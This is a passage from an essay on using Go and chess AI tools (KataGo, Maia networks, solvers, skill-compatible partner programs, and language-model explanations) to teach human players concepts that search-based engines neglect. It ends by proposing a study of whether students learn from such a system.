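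Changing komi makes KataGo take account of points it would otherwise ignore, but it doesn't supply knowledge that KataGo lacks. KataGo still chose losing moves in some of Husna and Müller's puzzles, where White had no points to spare. The change can also alter the right answer, because a concession that is sensible with a large lead loses the game when the lead is half a point. So this method is good for teaching players to count points, but it can't teach them when to give up part of a lead for safety.

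A solver with the concept built in is often a better source. MoHex can identify many dead cells in Hex directly, and the solver that Husna and Müller used can often identify the move with the best incentive in a Go endgame. These solvers give the student a reason for the move as well as the answer, while a tablebase gives only the answer.

A solver also works regardless of whether the agent neglects the concept out of indifference or because its search serves the same purpose. But it works only in certain positions. The Go solver can handle endgames with solutions more than 60 moves long, but only if secure stones separate the remaining areas. Nobody appears to have compared students taught with such a solver to students taught with an ordinary engine.

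Players can also question an agent by trying moves. Morse described guessing that a different move would be half a point better, finding that KataGo rated it three points worse, and then trying to work out why. Morse thinks this has made concepts easier for strong players to learn, but warns that people who look at the answer first never form a question. Morse also thinks weaker players have become too confident that a move is right when KataGo rates it highly. This method requires the student to suspect that a concept matters, so it is least useful to a beginner who has never heard of the concept.

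### Programs that predict what people will play

A program trained on human games can help a teacher work out what a particular student is likely to miss. The Maia chess networks learn from such games and, according to the project's website, Maia Chess, aim to play the human move, not necessarily the best one. The original version matched people's moves over 50 per cent of the time. *Amadeus* (2026) reports 57.1 per cent for Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on fast online games from 2023 to 2025, with all skill levels equally represented.

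KataGo has a similar network for Go, released in July 2024. It predicts moves for players of different ranks and, according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, can imitate professionals from as far back as 1800. A teacher could use it to look up what players did before superhuman programs existed, including habits that today's players may have given up.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the network to choose which mistakes a student should review. Suppose a student makes two mistakes that each lose three points, so an ordinary engine would treat them as equally important. The network predicts that 10 per cent of slightly stronger players would have found the right move in the first position, and 70 per cent in the second. The second mistake is probably the better one to study, because the student is closer to being able to avoid it.

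A network that predicts human moves helps when the agent uses search where a person would need a concept. A strong engine may easily solve a position that most club players get wrong, and the network can identify that position as hard for them. But if nearly everyone at a student's level follows a poor rule, the network will predict moves that follow it, so the teacher still needs a strong engine or a solver to check which moves are good.

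The percentage of matching moves is also an incomplete measure of how well such a network represents people. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises this measure for ignoring how much people's choices vary. If 60 per cent of players choose one move and 40 per cent another, a network that always predicts the first will score 60 per cent but won't show a teacher that many players choose the second.

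Recent work has tried to model individual players. Continuing to train Maia-2 on one person's games helps little when there are few of them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports an improvement of only 0.5 percentage points. The paper's alternative, Maia4All, first learns from players with thousands of recorded games, then starts its model of a new player from the most similar ones. *Matilda* (2026) notes that this needs only about 20 games from the new player. Matilda combines a human-style network with an engine's search to model players rated above 2500. These systems were built to predict a player's moves, but a tutor would also need to know what help would change them.

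The results from Jiao and colleagues suggest one way to look for that help. A tutor could enter the student's rating into Maia-2 and raise it step by step until the predicted move changes to the right one. Positions where this happens at a rating slightly above the student's would be natural exercises, though someone would still have to test whether practising them helps.

### Choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow

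The best move can depend on who plays the next one. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) by pairing strong chess programs with a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the bottom fifth on the website Lichess.

In one of the two team games, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. Suppose a sharp move leads to a 90 per cent chance of winning if the strong partner plays next but only 40 per cent if the weak partner does. For a quieter move, the chances are 80 and 70 per cent. The sharp move is better for the strong program alone, but the quieter one is better for the team because its average chance of winning is 75 per cent, compared with 65 for the sharp move.

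In the other game, known as hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it. People play this too, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the stronger partner, he often picks moves that aren't the best but suit his partner.

The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- **Tree** adds a search to Maia, so it expects both sides to play like people.
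- **Expector** uses models of the players to look a short way ahead, and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning.
- **Attuned** is a version of Leela with extra training on games played in these teams.

Each played against a team of Leela and the same weak version of Maia, and all three scored above 50 per cent in both games. Expector did best in the coin-flip game, with 66.5 per cent, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60 per cent. Their success as partners didn't come from being stronger players, since in ordinary chess against Leela the coin-flip version of Expector scored only 14 per cent and Tree scored 0.5 per cent.

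In the coin-flip game, Expector played slightly worse than Leela, but its weak partner played better than Leela's. Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21, a difference four times as large. This partner's advantage over its opponent was greatest in winning positions, where an ordinary AlphaZero-style agent gains least from keeping the game simple.

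Some of this advantage came from setting problems for the other team's weak player, which isn't the same as helping a student. Expector and Tree did both, but Attuned showed no immediate helping effect. A tutor based on this work should probably be rewarded only for improvement in the student's own moves.

The fit between partners also matters. Expector's median score fell to 53.3 per cent when it played with models of 23 individual players but used only a general model of someone with a similar rating. It still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. Partners designed for Maia lost when a weakened version of Stockfish, about as strong as Maia, replaced it. A tutor may therefore need to know how a student plays as well as how strong the student is.

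This is the most direct remedy for the neglect of concepts that search replaces, because it penalises a strong move that the partner can't follow up. It could encourage simple positions without anyone having to define "simple". But Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players for future work. Even a good partner may also teach little. A student could win more games alongside Expector because it avoids difficult positions, yet be no better at handling those positions alone.

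### Explaining the move

An explanation could give the student a rule to use when the agent isn't there. Cui, Ling and Ng came closest to testing this by giving students a language model's description of Stockfish's plan, but the students could read the description while they played.

The description also started from Stockfish's plan. If the engine plays a slow win because every move wins, a language model can explain that plan clearly and still teach the wrong lesson. Press and Golubev's method depends less on one engine's plan, but it leaves out positions with overwhelming leads.

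A better system could combine several of these tools. A human-style network would predict which good moves the student could follow up, and a strong engine or solver would check that those moves keep the win. The language model would then explain the easiest of those moves. This would help teach concepts the agent ignores because it doesn't need them, and the check would catch some of the rules that are poor guides.

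To find out whether students learn from such a system, researchers would have to test them without it. They could teach one group with explanations of the engine's chosen move and another with explanations of the easiest winning move. A few weeks later, both groups would play new winning positions without help against opponents of their own level. The researchers could count how many of these positions each group won, and how often a player failed to win because they chose a line that was too hard to follow.
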